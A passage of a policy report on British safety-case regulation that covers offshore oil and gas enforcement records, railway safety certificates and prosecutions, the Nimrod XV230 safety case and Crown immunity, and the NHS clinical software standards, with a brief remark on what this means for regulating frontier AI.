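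When a company does not follow its accepted safety case, inspectors should act on significant matters and not on oversights or details that pose no serious risk. This is sensible because a medium-sized platform's safety case runs to 390 to 610 pages, by an estimate Steinzor cites. HSE treats an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention because it bases acceptance on the document alone. A regulator that does not check every claim before giving permission needs a credible way to punish false claims afterwards.

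### The enforcement record

HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) contains ten years of figures on notices, releases of oil and gas, and deaths. HSE grades releases as minor, significant or major.

| Year | Improvement notices | Prohibition notices | Significant and major releases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13 | 4 | 47 | 1 |
| 2013 | 20 | 5 | 48 | 0 |
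| 2014 | 43 | 7 | 33 | 2 |
| 2015 | 34 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| 2016 | 38 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 2017 | 37 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| 2019 | 20 | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| 2020 | 24 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| 2021 | 28 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Over the decade HSE served 287 improvement notices and 35 prohibition notices. A ministerial answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament in *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, gives slightly different totals for some years and attributes about half of the improvement notices served in 2016 and 2017 to maintenance. HSE served no prohibition notices in 2022, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2024 it served 21 improvement notices and two prohibition notices, according to *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025), a summary of HSE's figures by Brenig Moore of the training company Astutis.

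Inspectors find far more failings than they serve notices for. They raised 752 failings with operators and served 28 notices in 2021, and raised 616 and served 23 in 2024, or about one notice for every 27 failings in both years. Most of the rest lead to a letter that sets out what the operator must do, and HSE does not normally close an issue until it can verify that the operator has done it. Moore suspects that this collaborative approach suits a regime built on safety cases, but doubts that it is enough when maintenance failings recur every year. In 2024 inspectors rated 30 per cent of the topics they scored as poor or worse, up from 26 per cent in 2021.

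It is much harder to find out how often HSE refuses a safety case. Its 2021 report counts 492 completed assessments in five years but gives no figures for refusals or suspensions. Even a low number of refusals would be difficult to interpret, because an operator that learns during assessment that its argument will fail can revise it, and HSE then records an acceptance.

Prosecutions are rare. Courts convicted one company in 2021, and Moore reports three prosecutions in 2023 and none in 2024. The largest fine for an offshore safety offence appears to be £3 million, imposed on ConocoPhillips in 2016 for gas releases on a platform off Lincolnshire. A few months earlier, a court in Aberdeen fined Total £1.125 million for the 2012 blowout at its Elgin platform, where a well leaked gas for more than seven weeks.

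Recent fines have been smaller. BP was fined £650,000 in 2023 over a worker's fatal fall in 2014, and Shell £560,000 in 2025 over a release on its Brent Charlie platform in 2017. Both companies kept operating during the eight or more years between the incident and the fine. A platform producing 20,000 barrels of oil a day would bring in about $1.4 million (more than £1 million) daily at an assumed price of $70 a barrel. Either fine is less than a day's sales from such a platform, so here too a shutdown is the greater threat.

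### What the accident figures can show

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988. Accidents killed 380 people offshore between 1965 and 2000, or about six a year excluding the 167 Piper Alpha deaths. HSE counted four deaths between 2012 and 2021, but its count excludes helicopter flights, and four people travelling from a platform died in a crash off Shetland in August 2013. HSE counted no deaths in 2022, as The Press and Journal reported in *HSE reports 175 dangerous occurrences for North Sea*, and none in 2024.

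The figures for releases are less clear. Significant and major releases fell by about two-thirds between 2012 and 2021, but some of that fall is due to a change in how HSE classified spills of fuel and other liquids. Unvalidated figures from the industry body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) show no major releases from 2023 to 2025. They show 21 significant releases in 2023 (OEUK, *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4*, 2025), 27 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 (OEUK, *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4*, 2026).

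The total number of releases fell from 105 in 2012 to 91 in 2021, but production fell too, and the rate was the same in both years, at 67 releases for every million barrels of oil equivalent produced per day. HSE warned the industry in 2018 that safety performance was stagnating, as it recalls in *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). Serious releases have probably become rarer, but the overall record does not show steady improvement.

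None of this shows how much of the improvement since 1988 came from safety cases and how much from the powers behind them. Britain introduced the duty to write a safety case and the requirement to have it accepted in 1993, shortly after replacing the regulator. New rules on fire, explosion and evacuation followed in 1995. Technology also improved, and the disaster must have frightened managers into spending more on safety. HSE's published data on releases start in 1992, so there is no comparable series from before the reforms.

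The effect of the powers is hard to isolate because Britain has never had similar platforms whose operators wrote safety cases that no regulator could reject. For a time from 1977, inspectors could serve notices but had no safety cases to check. The Piper Alpha disaster happened under that system, but the inspectors were also too few and poorly guided, so it does not show what well-used powers could have achieved without safety cases. Deaths are also now so rare that a single major accident could reverse the trend.

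### Steinzor's case against importing the regime

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a vast oil spill. The US government then began to look at the British model. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) that officials were considering a hybrid of safety cases and traditional detailed rules, and that advocates predicted far fewer spills. Steinzor argued that the United States should not adopt safety cases.

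Steinzor objected first to secrecy. Company managers, their consultants and the regulator can read a British offshore safety case in full, but a workers' representative can do so only in limited circumstances. Academics and campaigners cannot check whether the arguments are sound or whether the regulator accepts bad ones. American environmental permits, by contrast, are public. She also noted that the US has inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office to audit its regulators, and she saw no equivalent for Britain's offshore regime.

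Her second objection was that the American regulator was far too small. It had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. Reading and testing thousands of safety cases, each hundreds of pages long, would take many times that number, and she did not expect Congress to pay for them. Without enough staff, the regulator would have to take the companies' word for what the documents said. This is a strong objection, given what Cullen found about the Department of Energy.

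Steinzor's best evidence came from HSE, whose inspectors had examined about 100 British installations, all of which should have had accepted safety cases. They reported in 2007 that the general condition of the plant was poor on more than half of them. The ventilation systems meant to keep gas and smoke out of the crew's shelter failed in some way in 64 per cent of tests. Some companies had used generic safety standards across different installations, without measurable criteria such as a maximum closing time for valves.

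She also argued, less convincingly, that Britain tolerates too much risk, because its guidance accepts a one-in-1,000 annual chance of death for a worker and values a life at £1 million. One in 1,000 is the most that HSE will normally tolerate, and the operator must still reduce the risk below that level where it reasonably can. Her paper also mentions a multiplier of six for offshore work, which would raise the spending threshold to about £6 million for each death prevented.

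The main reply was the North Sea's safety record. William Reilly, who co-chaired the national commission on the spill, said that the death rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, although the North Sea was a harsher place to work. Offshore Engineer reported his remarks in *Safety case may be in store for US*. The commission later endorsed the British approach, to Steinzor's dismay.

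Steinzor compared drilling contractors' injury figures for American and European waters from 2007 to 2009 and found less of a difference than she expected. Lost-time injuries were more frequent in European waters, but the same figures record five deaths in American waters and one in European waters, for similar hours of work. That is consistent with Reilly's ratio, although six deaths are too few to support a firm conclusion. The data are also voluntarily reported and unaudited, and they cover other European countries besides Britain. Steinzor rightly said that minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

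HSE charges offshore companies for assessing their safety cases and inspecting their installations, so it depends less on the annual budget. It can still run short of specialists, and the campaigning magazine Hazards has complained that HSE's offshore division was shrinking. HSE now regulates more than 340 offshore installations, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*, and it inspected 112 in 2021.

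Keeping safety cases secret is harder to defend. Operators may have good reasons to withhold some details from saboteurs or competitors, but these hardly justify keeping the whole argument from the public. The regulator's power to board installations makes this secrecy less dangerous. HSE discovered the failing ventilation systems by testing them, and it published what it found. If the safety cases had also been kept from HSE, or if HSE had been unable to inspect, the failures might have been discovered only during a fire.

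Steinzor wanted the law to require the best available safety technology and to impose strong civil and criminal liability, which she thought more likely than safety cases to change companies' behaviour. The US instead required operators to adopt safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes these as borrowing many of the principles of the North Sea regimes. An operator must have such a system and submit it to audits, but it does not need the regulator to accept the system before starting work.

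## Railways: safety certificates, revocation and prosecution

An offshore operator breaks the law if it departs from its accepted safety case. Train companies were in much the same position from 1994 until 2006, when ministers abolished the railway safety case. Train companies now need a certificate from ORR, which grants it based on how they manage safety. ORR can still refuse or withdraw permission and prosecute, so a permissioning regime can keep these powers without a safety case.

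### Who judged the railway safety case

In the 1990s the government broke up British Rail and sold it. Railtrack took over the track and signals, and other companies ran the trains. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* prohibited any of them from operating without an accepted safety case. HSE judged Railtrack's case, but Railtrack judged those of the train companies, which were its customers. Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the train companies' procedures would allow it to meet its own safety duties.

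On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. The two train companies and Railtrack each needed an accepted safety case by law to operate.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, made a year later, gave HSE the decision on every safety case. Railtrack still had to scrutinise the train companies' cases and send HSE a recommendation, along with a report from an independent assessor. An independent body also had to audit the companies at least once a year.

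The 2000 regulations also gave the public a right to inspect accepted safety cases, apart from confidential and security-sensitive details. This weakens the argument for keeping offshore safety cases secret, since the railways, also a hazardous industry, already had theirs open to inspection.

### What the 2006 regulations changed

A 2004 European directive required a common system of railway safety certificates. Britain implemented most of the directive through *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, known as ROGS. Train operators now need a safety certificate, and companies that manage track or stations need a safety authorisation. ORR also took over HSE's enforcement role on the railways in 2006.

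The government also wanted to move inspectors from assessing documents to checking what operators did on the ground, according to the Department for Transport and Office of Rail and Road's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2021).

Both documents are based on a safety management system, which is the organisation and arrangements a company uses to keep its operation safe. The system must cover responsibilities, training, audits, accident investigation and the assessment of new risks. A safety case is an argument that a particular operation is safe enough, whereas a description of a management system mostly explains how the company will find and control its risks. The two overlapped on the railways, because much of the old railway safety case already described management arrangements.

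The two sets of regulations differ more in what they let the regulator and the company do:

| | Safety case (2000 regulations) | Safety certificate (ROGS) |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator accepts | The case for health and safety in the document | Evidence that the management system and operating arrangements meet the requirements |
| Expiry | None, but a review at least every three years unless HSE set another interval | After five years at most |
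| Changes by the company | Material revisions need prior acceptance | Substantial changes to the type or extent of the operation need prior approval; major changes to the management system need only notification |
| Regulator's power to demand a revision | On any matter, with reasons | Only after a substantial change in safety law |
| Failure to follow the document | An offence in itself | No direct equivalent |
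| Withdrawal of permission | No express power | A duty to revoke on stated grounds |

Suppose a company states in its documents that it will test its drivers' knowledge of each route every six months, then misses a test. Under the 2000 regulations, this was an offence unless the company had a defence. Under ROGS, prosecutors would have to show more than the missed test, for example that the company no longer maintained an adequate management system or had not carried out a measure identified in its risk assessment. ROGS therefore makes the certificate binding but gives the company more freedom over the documents behind it.

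This freedom helps a company whose operation changes often, because it can improve a procedure without waiting for approval. But the company can also weaken a procedure and tell ORR afterwards. A regulator of frontier AI would face the same choice about whether to require approval before changes, because developers revise their models and safety frameworks far more often than a train company changes its routes.

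Operators must still assess risk, and regulation 19 requires them to record their methods, calculations and assumptions, much as the old safety case did. Operators keep these records, and an inspector can demand them. The public can still inspect the certificate and the documents it refers to, but has no right under the regulations to see the risk assessment records.

It is hard to tell whether the change improved or reduced safety. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) concluded that ROGS was working well, and 71 per cent of the 56 respondents to its survey agreed. The 2021 review received only 32 responses, none of them from a trade union or passenger group. Most respondents to both surveys were companies in the industry, which stood to benefit from less paperwork. Neither survey can show what the accident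 record would have been if safety cases had continued.

### Getting a certificate

Under regulation 3 of ROGS, nobody may run a train on the main line without a current certificate and a management system that meets the requirements. The track manager must not let an operator without a certificate use the track. An operator that tried to run trains without one would therefore need Network Rail, the public body that replaced Railtrack in 2002, to break the law too. ROGS was made under the 1974 Act, so a breach is an offence under that Act.

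A main-line certificate has two parts. In Part A, ORR accepts the company's general safety management system, and in Part B it accepts the arrangements for the particular operation. The applicant must consult its employees' safety representatives and inform Network Rail, recognised unions and passenger bodies, which have 28 days to comment. ORR then decides whether the applicant has provided sufficient evidence, and must give reasons either way.

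ORR has four months to decide on an application, starting when it receives the last information it has asked for. If it misses the deadline, the applicant is not allowed onto the network by default, but can appeal as though ORR had refused.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Safety Certificate* (2025) for Vintage Trains, a company that runs heritage trains, is two pages long, compared with several hundred for an offshore safety case. This Part A document confirms that ORR has accepted the company's system, and it still refers to the European directive more than five years after Britain left the EU.

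Trams do not need safety certificates, and neither do systems on which no vehicle may exceed 40 kilometres per hour. Their operators must still have a safety management system, but no regulator has to accept it before they carry passengers. In its 2016 review, the Department for Transport counted 73 holders of certificates or authorisations, compared with nine modern tramways and more than 250 heritage and tourist lines that needed neither.

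### Revocation on paper

Regulation 15 of ROGS sets a stricter test for revocation than the nuclear licensing law, which lists no grounds. ORR "shall revoke" a certificate if it is satisfied that the holder no longer meets the certificate's conditions and that this creates a significant risk. It can also revoke a certificate that the holder has left unused for a year after issue.

Before revoking a certificate, ORR must give the company at least 28 days to respond. The company can then appeal to the Secretary of State, and regulation 27 suspends the revocation until the appeal ends. An operator that ORR considers dangerous could therefore keep its certificate for months by appealing, although an inspector could still stop its trains with a prohibition notice. Offshore, by contrast, a suspended safety case stays suspended during an appeal.

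The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) is not known to have revoked a certificate for safety reasons. It publishes its refusal and revocation letters, according to its *Safety certificates and safety authorisations*. The closest known case is West Coast Railway Company, which runs steam excursions on the main line and twice faced revocation within a year.

### The West Coast case

On 7 March 2015 one of the company's steam trains passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett junction in Wiltshire and stopped across the main line. It missed an express by less than a minute (Office of Rail and Road, 2016). The crew had interfered with a system designed to brake a train automatically if it passes a red signal.

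Network Rail served a suspension notice on the company on 2 April, before ORR began its own process (Railway Herald, *ORR considers revoking WCR safety certificate*, 2015). ORR formally warned the company on 17 April that it might lose its certificate.

The company then recruited a non-executive director, a general manager and more safety staff. Ian Prosser, the chief inspector of railways, concluded that there was no longer a significant risk requiring revocation, according to the Office of Rail and Road's letter of 19 May, *Revocation of Safety Certificate* (2015). ORR served an improvement notice instead, and the company complied with it by 17 July.

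The improvement did not last. On 2 October a fireman on another of the company's steam locomotives, near Doncaster, switched off the same type of braking system, and the company did not tell ORR. The new general manager resigned, and ORR came to believe that the chairman was overruling staff who were trying to enforce the safety rules. On 9 December ORR began a second revocation process.

In a February 2016 letter, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) found that the company was breaching the conditions of its certificate and that the failings created a significant risk. It concluded that the criteria for revocation "have been met". The company had argued that revocation should be a last resort, but ORR rejected this because ROGS obliged it to revoke when the criteria were met.

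ORR nevertheless decided not to revoke the certificate. It considered a prohibition notice more proportionate, citing the company's proposed reforms and many letters of support. This is difficult to reconcile with the word "shall" in regulation 15. One possible answer is that stopping the trains removed the risk, but ORR did not rely on that argument. In practice, a regulator can often avoid using a mandatory power if it doesn't want to use it.

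The notice banned the company from running trains on the main line from 18 February. ORR told the company it expected an independent chief executive, qualified executives in charge of safety and engineering, and a smaller role for the chairman. The managing director said the company was pleased to keep its certificate and "somewhat disappointed" by the notice (Rail Magazine, *ORR prohibits West Coast Railway Company*, 2016). ORR lifted the ban on 23 March after changes at the company (Office of Rail and Road, *ORR lifts Prohibition Notice on West Coast Railways*, 2016).

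The ban lasted less than five weeks, probably in a quiet season for steam excursions, but it brought changes that the threat of revocation and an improvement notice had failed to secure the previous year. It also worked better than revocation would have, because an appeal would not have suspended it automatically. Its weakness was that the company could continue to run trains for ten weeks after the December warning while ORR considered its arguments.

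The criminal case over Wootton Bassett ended after the company had been banned, reorganised and allowed back. On 27 June 2016 Swindon Crown Court fined the company £200,000 and ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs, according to the Office of Rail and Road's record of the prosecution. The driver received a four-month suspended prison sentence.

ORR has revoked a different kind of permission for the same company, an exemption held by Network Rail that let some of the company's old carriages run despite the usual ban on hinged doors without central locking. Office of Rail and Road's *Certificate of Revocation* (2024) ended the exemption from the day it was issued. The decision followed a long dispute and a High Court case (Readly, 2024), and affected the Jacobite, the company's steam service in the Scottish Highlands. ORR could remove a specific danger without closing the business, because the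 company could still run suitable carriages.

### Four fatal accidents and their prosecutions

The best-known railway prosecutions followed accidents that killed passengers:

| Accident | Deaths | Company convicted | Fine | Time from accident to sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladbroke Grove, October 1999 | 31 | Thames Trains | £2 million | 4½ years |
| Ladbroke Grove, October 1999 | 31 | Network Rail | £4 million | 7½ years |
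| Hatfield, October 2000 | 4 | Balfour Beatty | £10 million, cut to £7.5 million on appeal | 5 years |
| Hatfield, October 2000 | 4 | Network Rail | £3.5 million | 5 years |
| Croydon, November 2016 | 7 | Transport for London | £10 million | 6 years 8 months |
| Croydon, November 2016 | 7 | Tram Operations Limited | £4 million | 6 years 8 months |
| Carmont, August 2020 | 3 | Network Rail | £6.7 million | 3 years 1 month |

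All these convictions were for breaches of the general duties in the 1974 Act, so prosecutors did not need to prove that a safety case was badly argued or that a company had breached its certificate.

At Ladbroke Grove, Thames Trains had not trained its driver properly. Drivers had also passed the signal involved at red eight times in the previous six years, and Railtrack had failed to deal with the problem. HSE could have forced a change before the collision, so the accident also shows that a power to act immediately achieves little if the regulator does not use it.

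Both fines came late enough to lose much of their effect. Thames Trains had stopped running its franchise a few days before the court sentenced it in April 2004. Railtrack no longer existed by the time of the second fine in March 2007, so its publicly funded successor paid.

The Hatfield train derailed when a badly cracked rail broke under it. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known about the cracks for months but had not replaced the rail. Prosecutors charged both companies and several managers with manslaughter in 2003. They later dropped the charge against Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, along with safety charges against Railtrack's former chief executive.

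Five managers stood trial in 2005. In July the judge directed the jury to acquit them and Balfour Beatty of manslaughter. Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to a safety offence. In September the jury convicted Network Rail but cleared all five managers of the remaining safety charges, so no individual was punished. At the time, a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if prosecutors proved the offence against a senior individual who embodied the company, which was very difficult in a large organisation. The 2007 Act on corporate manslaughter removed that requirement.

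A tram in Croydon overturned after entering a sharp bend at 73 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 20. Transport for London, which owned the system, and Tram Operations Limited, which ran the trams, had not properly assessed or controlled the risk of a tram taking the bend too fast. Both pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted the driver, whom ORR had charged with failing to take reasonable care.

Because trams are exempt from certification, neither company had to convince ORR before the accident that its management system was adequate, and ORR had no certificate to revoke afterwards. It could still prosecute both companies. It is uncertain whether a review before the accident would have identified the danger of the bend. ORR later reviewed the regulation of tramways and helped set up a safety standards body for them, but trams remain exempt.

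The train at Carmont, in north-east Scotland, hit stones that heavy rain had washed onto the track from a drain. A contractor had not built the drain to its design, and Network Rail had not noticed this or inspected the drain properly. Network Rail also imposed no speed limit that morning despite the weather. The High Court in Aberdeen would have fined Network Rail £10 million but reduced the amount because it pleaded guilty.

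Revoking Network Rail's authorisation was never a realistic alternative, because it would have closed most of the national railway. As at Sellafield, the operator was too important to shut down, and any fine came largely from public money.

### Punishment after the event

Delays have continued in more recent cases. In 2025 a court fined Network Rail £3.75 million over the deaths of two track workers struck by a train at Margam in south Wales nearly six years earlier, in July 2019.

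In the summer of 2026 two trains collided at Elstow, near Bedford, killing one driver and injuring many other people. HSM's *Rail safety must stay on track* (2026) reported in July that the investigations were continuing. If they lead to a prosecution that takes as long as the four above, the court will pass sentence between 2029 and early 2034.

Some delay in prosecutions is unavoidable, because investigators have to establish the cause and defendants need time to prepare. But by the time a prosecution ends, the company may have new owners or managers, or may have stopped running trains. By contrast, the prohibition notice against West Coast took effect the day after ORR announced it.

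## Military aircraft and NHS software: safety cases required but weakly enforced

Military aircraft and NHS software both require safety cases, and they are the closest British examples of that duty without the powers that support it offshore or at a nuclear site. West Coast obeyed ORR's ban because running trains in defiance of it would have been a crime. No outside regulator could have given the Royal Air Force (RAF) such an order in 2006, when one of its aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. In English hospitals, nobody routinely checks whether software has the safety assessment required by official standards.

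### How XV230 caught fire

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire minutes after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 servicemen aboard. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment that contained a very hot air pipe. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the manufacturers had created this danger by fitting the pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

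The fire on Nimrod XV230 could start without any part failing. The aircraft was flying as designed and the RAF had maintained it correctly, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government created after the accident. An inspector who checked each part against its specification might have passed the whole aircraft. Safety cases are meant to fix this weakness, but the Nimrod already had one, finished 18 months before the fire.

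### Who wrote, checked and signed the safety case

BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed the fleet and was BAE's customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002, after the work had begun. These were the ministry's internal rules, so breaking them was not a criminal offence.

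When BAE presented its work at handover meetings in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30 per cent "unclassified" (with the risk ungraded). Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was left to do.

Anyone who read BAE's reports could have discovered this, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, a hot-air pipe in the same system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

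The document also contained plain errors of fact, which the Military Aviation Authority now uses to teach other teams what to avoid:

- Its authors relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment where XV230 later caught fire. No such system existed there.
- They wrote that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact crews used it routinely throughout a flight, to supply the air conditioning.
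- They relied on insulation around the pipework, although some sections had none and some of the rest was in poor condition.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 the operational aircraft had one a fortnight.

Talking to a Nimrod crew or a maintenance engineer would probably have exposed most of these. Haddon-Cave concluded that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. He believed a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

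The project team could have refused to sign and QinetiQ could have withheld its endorsement, but the team needed the Nimrods to keep flying and QinetiQ was working for the team. No outside body had to accept the safety case before the aircraft could fly. HSE would have been very unlikely to accept an offshore safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards unresolved, although it might well have believed the false statement about fire suppression, because it judges the document alone.

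### Paper safety

In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave warned against pursuing "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Paper safety means producing documents that satisfy a procedure without making the system safer. The review lists a dozen ways safety cases go wrong, and several explain how a company can spend years on a safety case that is of no use to anyone.

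Consultants wrote long, repetitive reports, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Ministry of Defence teams routinely outsourced the work to people who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors checked compliance with the procedure but not the quality of the argument. The finished Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton near Manchester, and the people operating Nimrods at RAF Kinloss did not know it existed.

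Haddon-Cave also thought that safety cases become self-fulfilling because the people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe, instead of looking for ways it might kill someone. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and bringing the work back inside the ministry. He also endorsed an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who argued that a safety case regime depends on somebody with the skill to challenge the claims. Kelly observed that organisations generally recognise that writing a safety case takes expertise, but often forget that criticising one does too.

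None of these faults is unique to the armed forces; offshore safety cases are also very long. But an offshore operator has to convince a regulator that can keep its platform shut, whereas the customer BAE had to convince wanted the work finished.

### Crown immunity and Crown censure

The Ministry of Defence is part of the Crown, the legal name for the central state. Section 48 of the 1974 Act applies the general duties to the Crown but exempts it from the sections on notices and offences, so nobody can prosecute the ministry under the Act for failing to protect its employees.

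HSE has administrative substitutes. It can issue Crown improvement and prohibition notices, which look like the statutory versions, but HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies* confirms that HSE cannot prosecute the Crown for ignoring them. Where the evidence would have justified prosecuting a company, HSE can hold a hearing and issue a Crown censure, an official reprimand that stays on the public record but carries no financial penalty.

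HSE lists 46 Crown censures between May 1999 and October 2024, of which 26 name the ministry or one of the armed services. HSE also censured its own laboratory after a hydrogen explosion in 2016. Censures can take as long as prosecutions. Private Conor McPherson died on a badly planned night firing exercise at Otterburn in August 2016, and HSE censured the ministry for it in May 2024. It had already censured the ministry in March 2015 for a soldier's death on another firing range. The earlier censure did not prevent McPherson's death, but a fine might not have done so either, since Sellafield's operator has kept returning to court despite paying several fines.

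The immunity has limits. According to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), individual officers and civil servants can be prosecuted under the 1974 Act if an offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect. The ministry itself can be charged with corporate manslaughter, with exceptions for certain military activities, but that law came into force only in 2008. HSE states that the 1974 Act does not cover the ministry's operations abroad, so even a censure over deaths in Afghanistan would have been legally doubtful. The RAF police opened an investigation after the review named two serving officers, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched*, but it does not appear to have led to a prosecution.

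Contractors have no immunity. On 14 June 2017 a Challenger 2 tank's gun exploded at Castlemartin Range in Pembrokeshire, killing two soldiers and injuring two others. Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land was responsible for producing the safety case for the tank and gun, and the ministry for ensuring that it was suitable and sufficient. HSE Network (2026) reported in July that HSE had authorised a charge against the company under section 3 of the 1974 Act and a Crown censure of the ministry under section 2. Neither decision is a finding of guilt. If the company is convicted, the court can impose an unlimited fine, whereas the ministry can receive at most a reprimand.

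### The military regulator

Haddon-Cave recommended a single independent regulator of military air safety, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work on 1 April 2010. The MAA is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which has eight regulators for areas ranging from diving to explosives.

The Defence Safety Authority gets its powers from the Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023), not from an Act of Parliament. The defence secretary signed the two-page charter and can amend it. It promises the regulators operational independence and enough resources. Their head, a senior military officer, answers to the defence secretary through a top civil servant and can go to the defence secretary directly if the department is not dealing with a concern. But under safety law the defence secretary is also the employer of everyone in the armed forces, so the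 duty holder decides what powers its regulator has.

Those powers are considerable on paper. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 01.3 Enforcement* (2025) provides for improvement notices, notices prohibiting an activity, and immediate stop notices, which an inspector can issue orally. The regulators can also withhold or withdraw permission. The table compares the position with that of an offshore company.

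| Kind of power | Offshore company | Military aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The regulator must accept the safety case | The MAA certifies new aircraft, but the heads of the services decide on release to service |
| Orders to stop | Disobedience is a crime | A commander can continue the activity if operations require it |
| Inspection | Statutory powers | Audits under the charter |
| Liability of the organisation | Unlimited fine | HSE can censure the ministry; manslaughter charge in some circumstances |
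| Liability of individuals | Prosecution | HSE can prosecute; the MAA can only refer people to their superiors or another authority |

The government withheld the decision on release to service from the MAA from the start. In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, David Blackburn quoted the defence secretary's explanation and complained that nobody in government would be directly accountable for another disaster.

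The "operational imperative" exception allows a commander with the right authorisation to carry on despite a prohibition if the military benefit outweighs the remaining risk. It matters most in cases like that of Nimrod XV230, which was on a mission in support of a war. There is a respectable argument for the exception, because soldiers who depend on a surveillance aircraft can die if it is grounded. But under today's rules, a regulator who had understood Hazard H73 could still have failed to keep XV230 on the ground.

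Paper safety persisted after the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), began work. The MAA acknowledges in its manual that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting them. It commissioned research on the problem. The findings were reported in October 2016, more than six years after the MAA began work, and the MAA then rewrote its guidance.

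### Culture, cuts and incompetence

Haddon-Cave thought the fundamental problems were of structure, culture and procedure, rather than missing legal powers. He devoted a chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, to what had happened inside the ministry. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years, while reorganising repeatedly and supplying two wars. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget.

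In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The fleet also stayed in service longer than planned because its replacement was late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

This account convincingly explains why experienced people signed a document they had not read properly. Legal powers would not have made BAE's engineers more careful or the project team less busy. An outside regulator can be just as negligent, as the Department of Energy's superficial inspections of Piper Alpha showed.

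But the ministry also cut many of its own safety checks. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and the flight safety inspectorate, stopped full airworthiness audits, and removed a layer of senior officers who supervised the Nimrod project team. The team's leader said he felt "abandoned". The ministry could do this because the checks existed only by its own decision. A nuclear operator under the same financial pressure could not abolish its safety committee without breaking its licence. The cultural explanation is therefore hard to separate from the lack of outside powers, because without those powers a ministry that put savings first could remove its own checks.

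The coroner who held the inquest recommended grounding the Nimrods until the ministry had made certain repairs, but he had no power to order it, and they continued to fly. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal test for reducing risk. If Haddon-Cave was right, a coroner with binding powers would have grounded the fleet because of a legal mistake, which is a fair argument for giving such powers to specialists.

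Critics of safety cases, including the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, often cite Nimrod. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that she gave too much space to the failure of what people merely "called" a safety case regime. The objection is fair up to a point, since Nimrod is poor evidence about regimes in which an independent regulator can reject a safety case, but it still gives good reason to think that a safety case can be worthless.

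### The NHS standards

Hospitals use software to prescribe drugs, display test results and book appointments, and a fault in any of these can hurt a patient. Two standards for the National Health Service (NHS) in England deal with this risk. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to identify how the system could harm patients and to write a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires the organisation using the system to do the same for its own setting.

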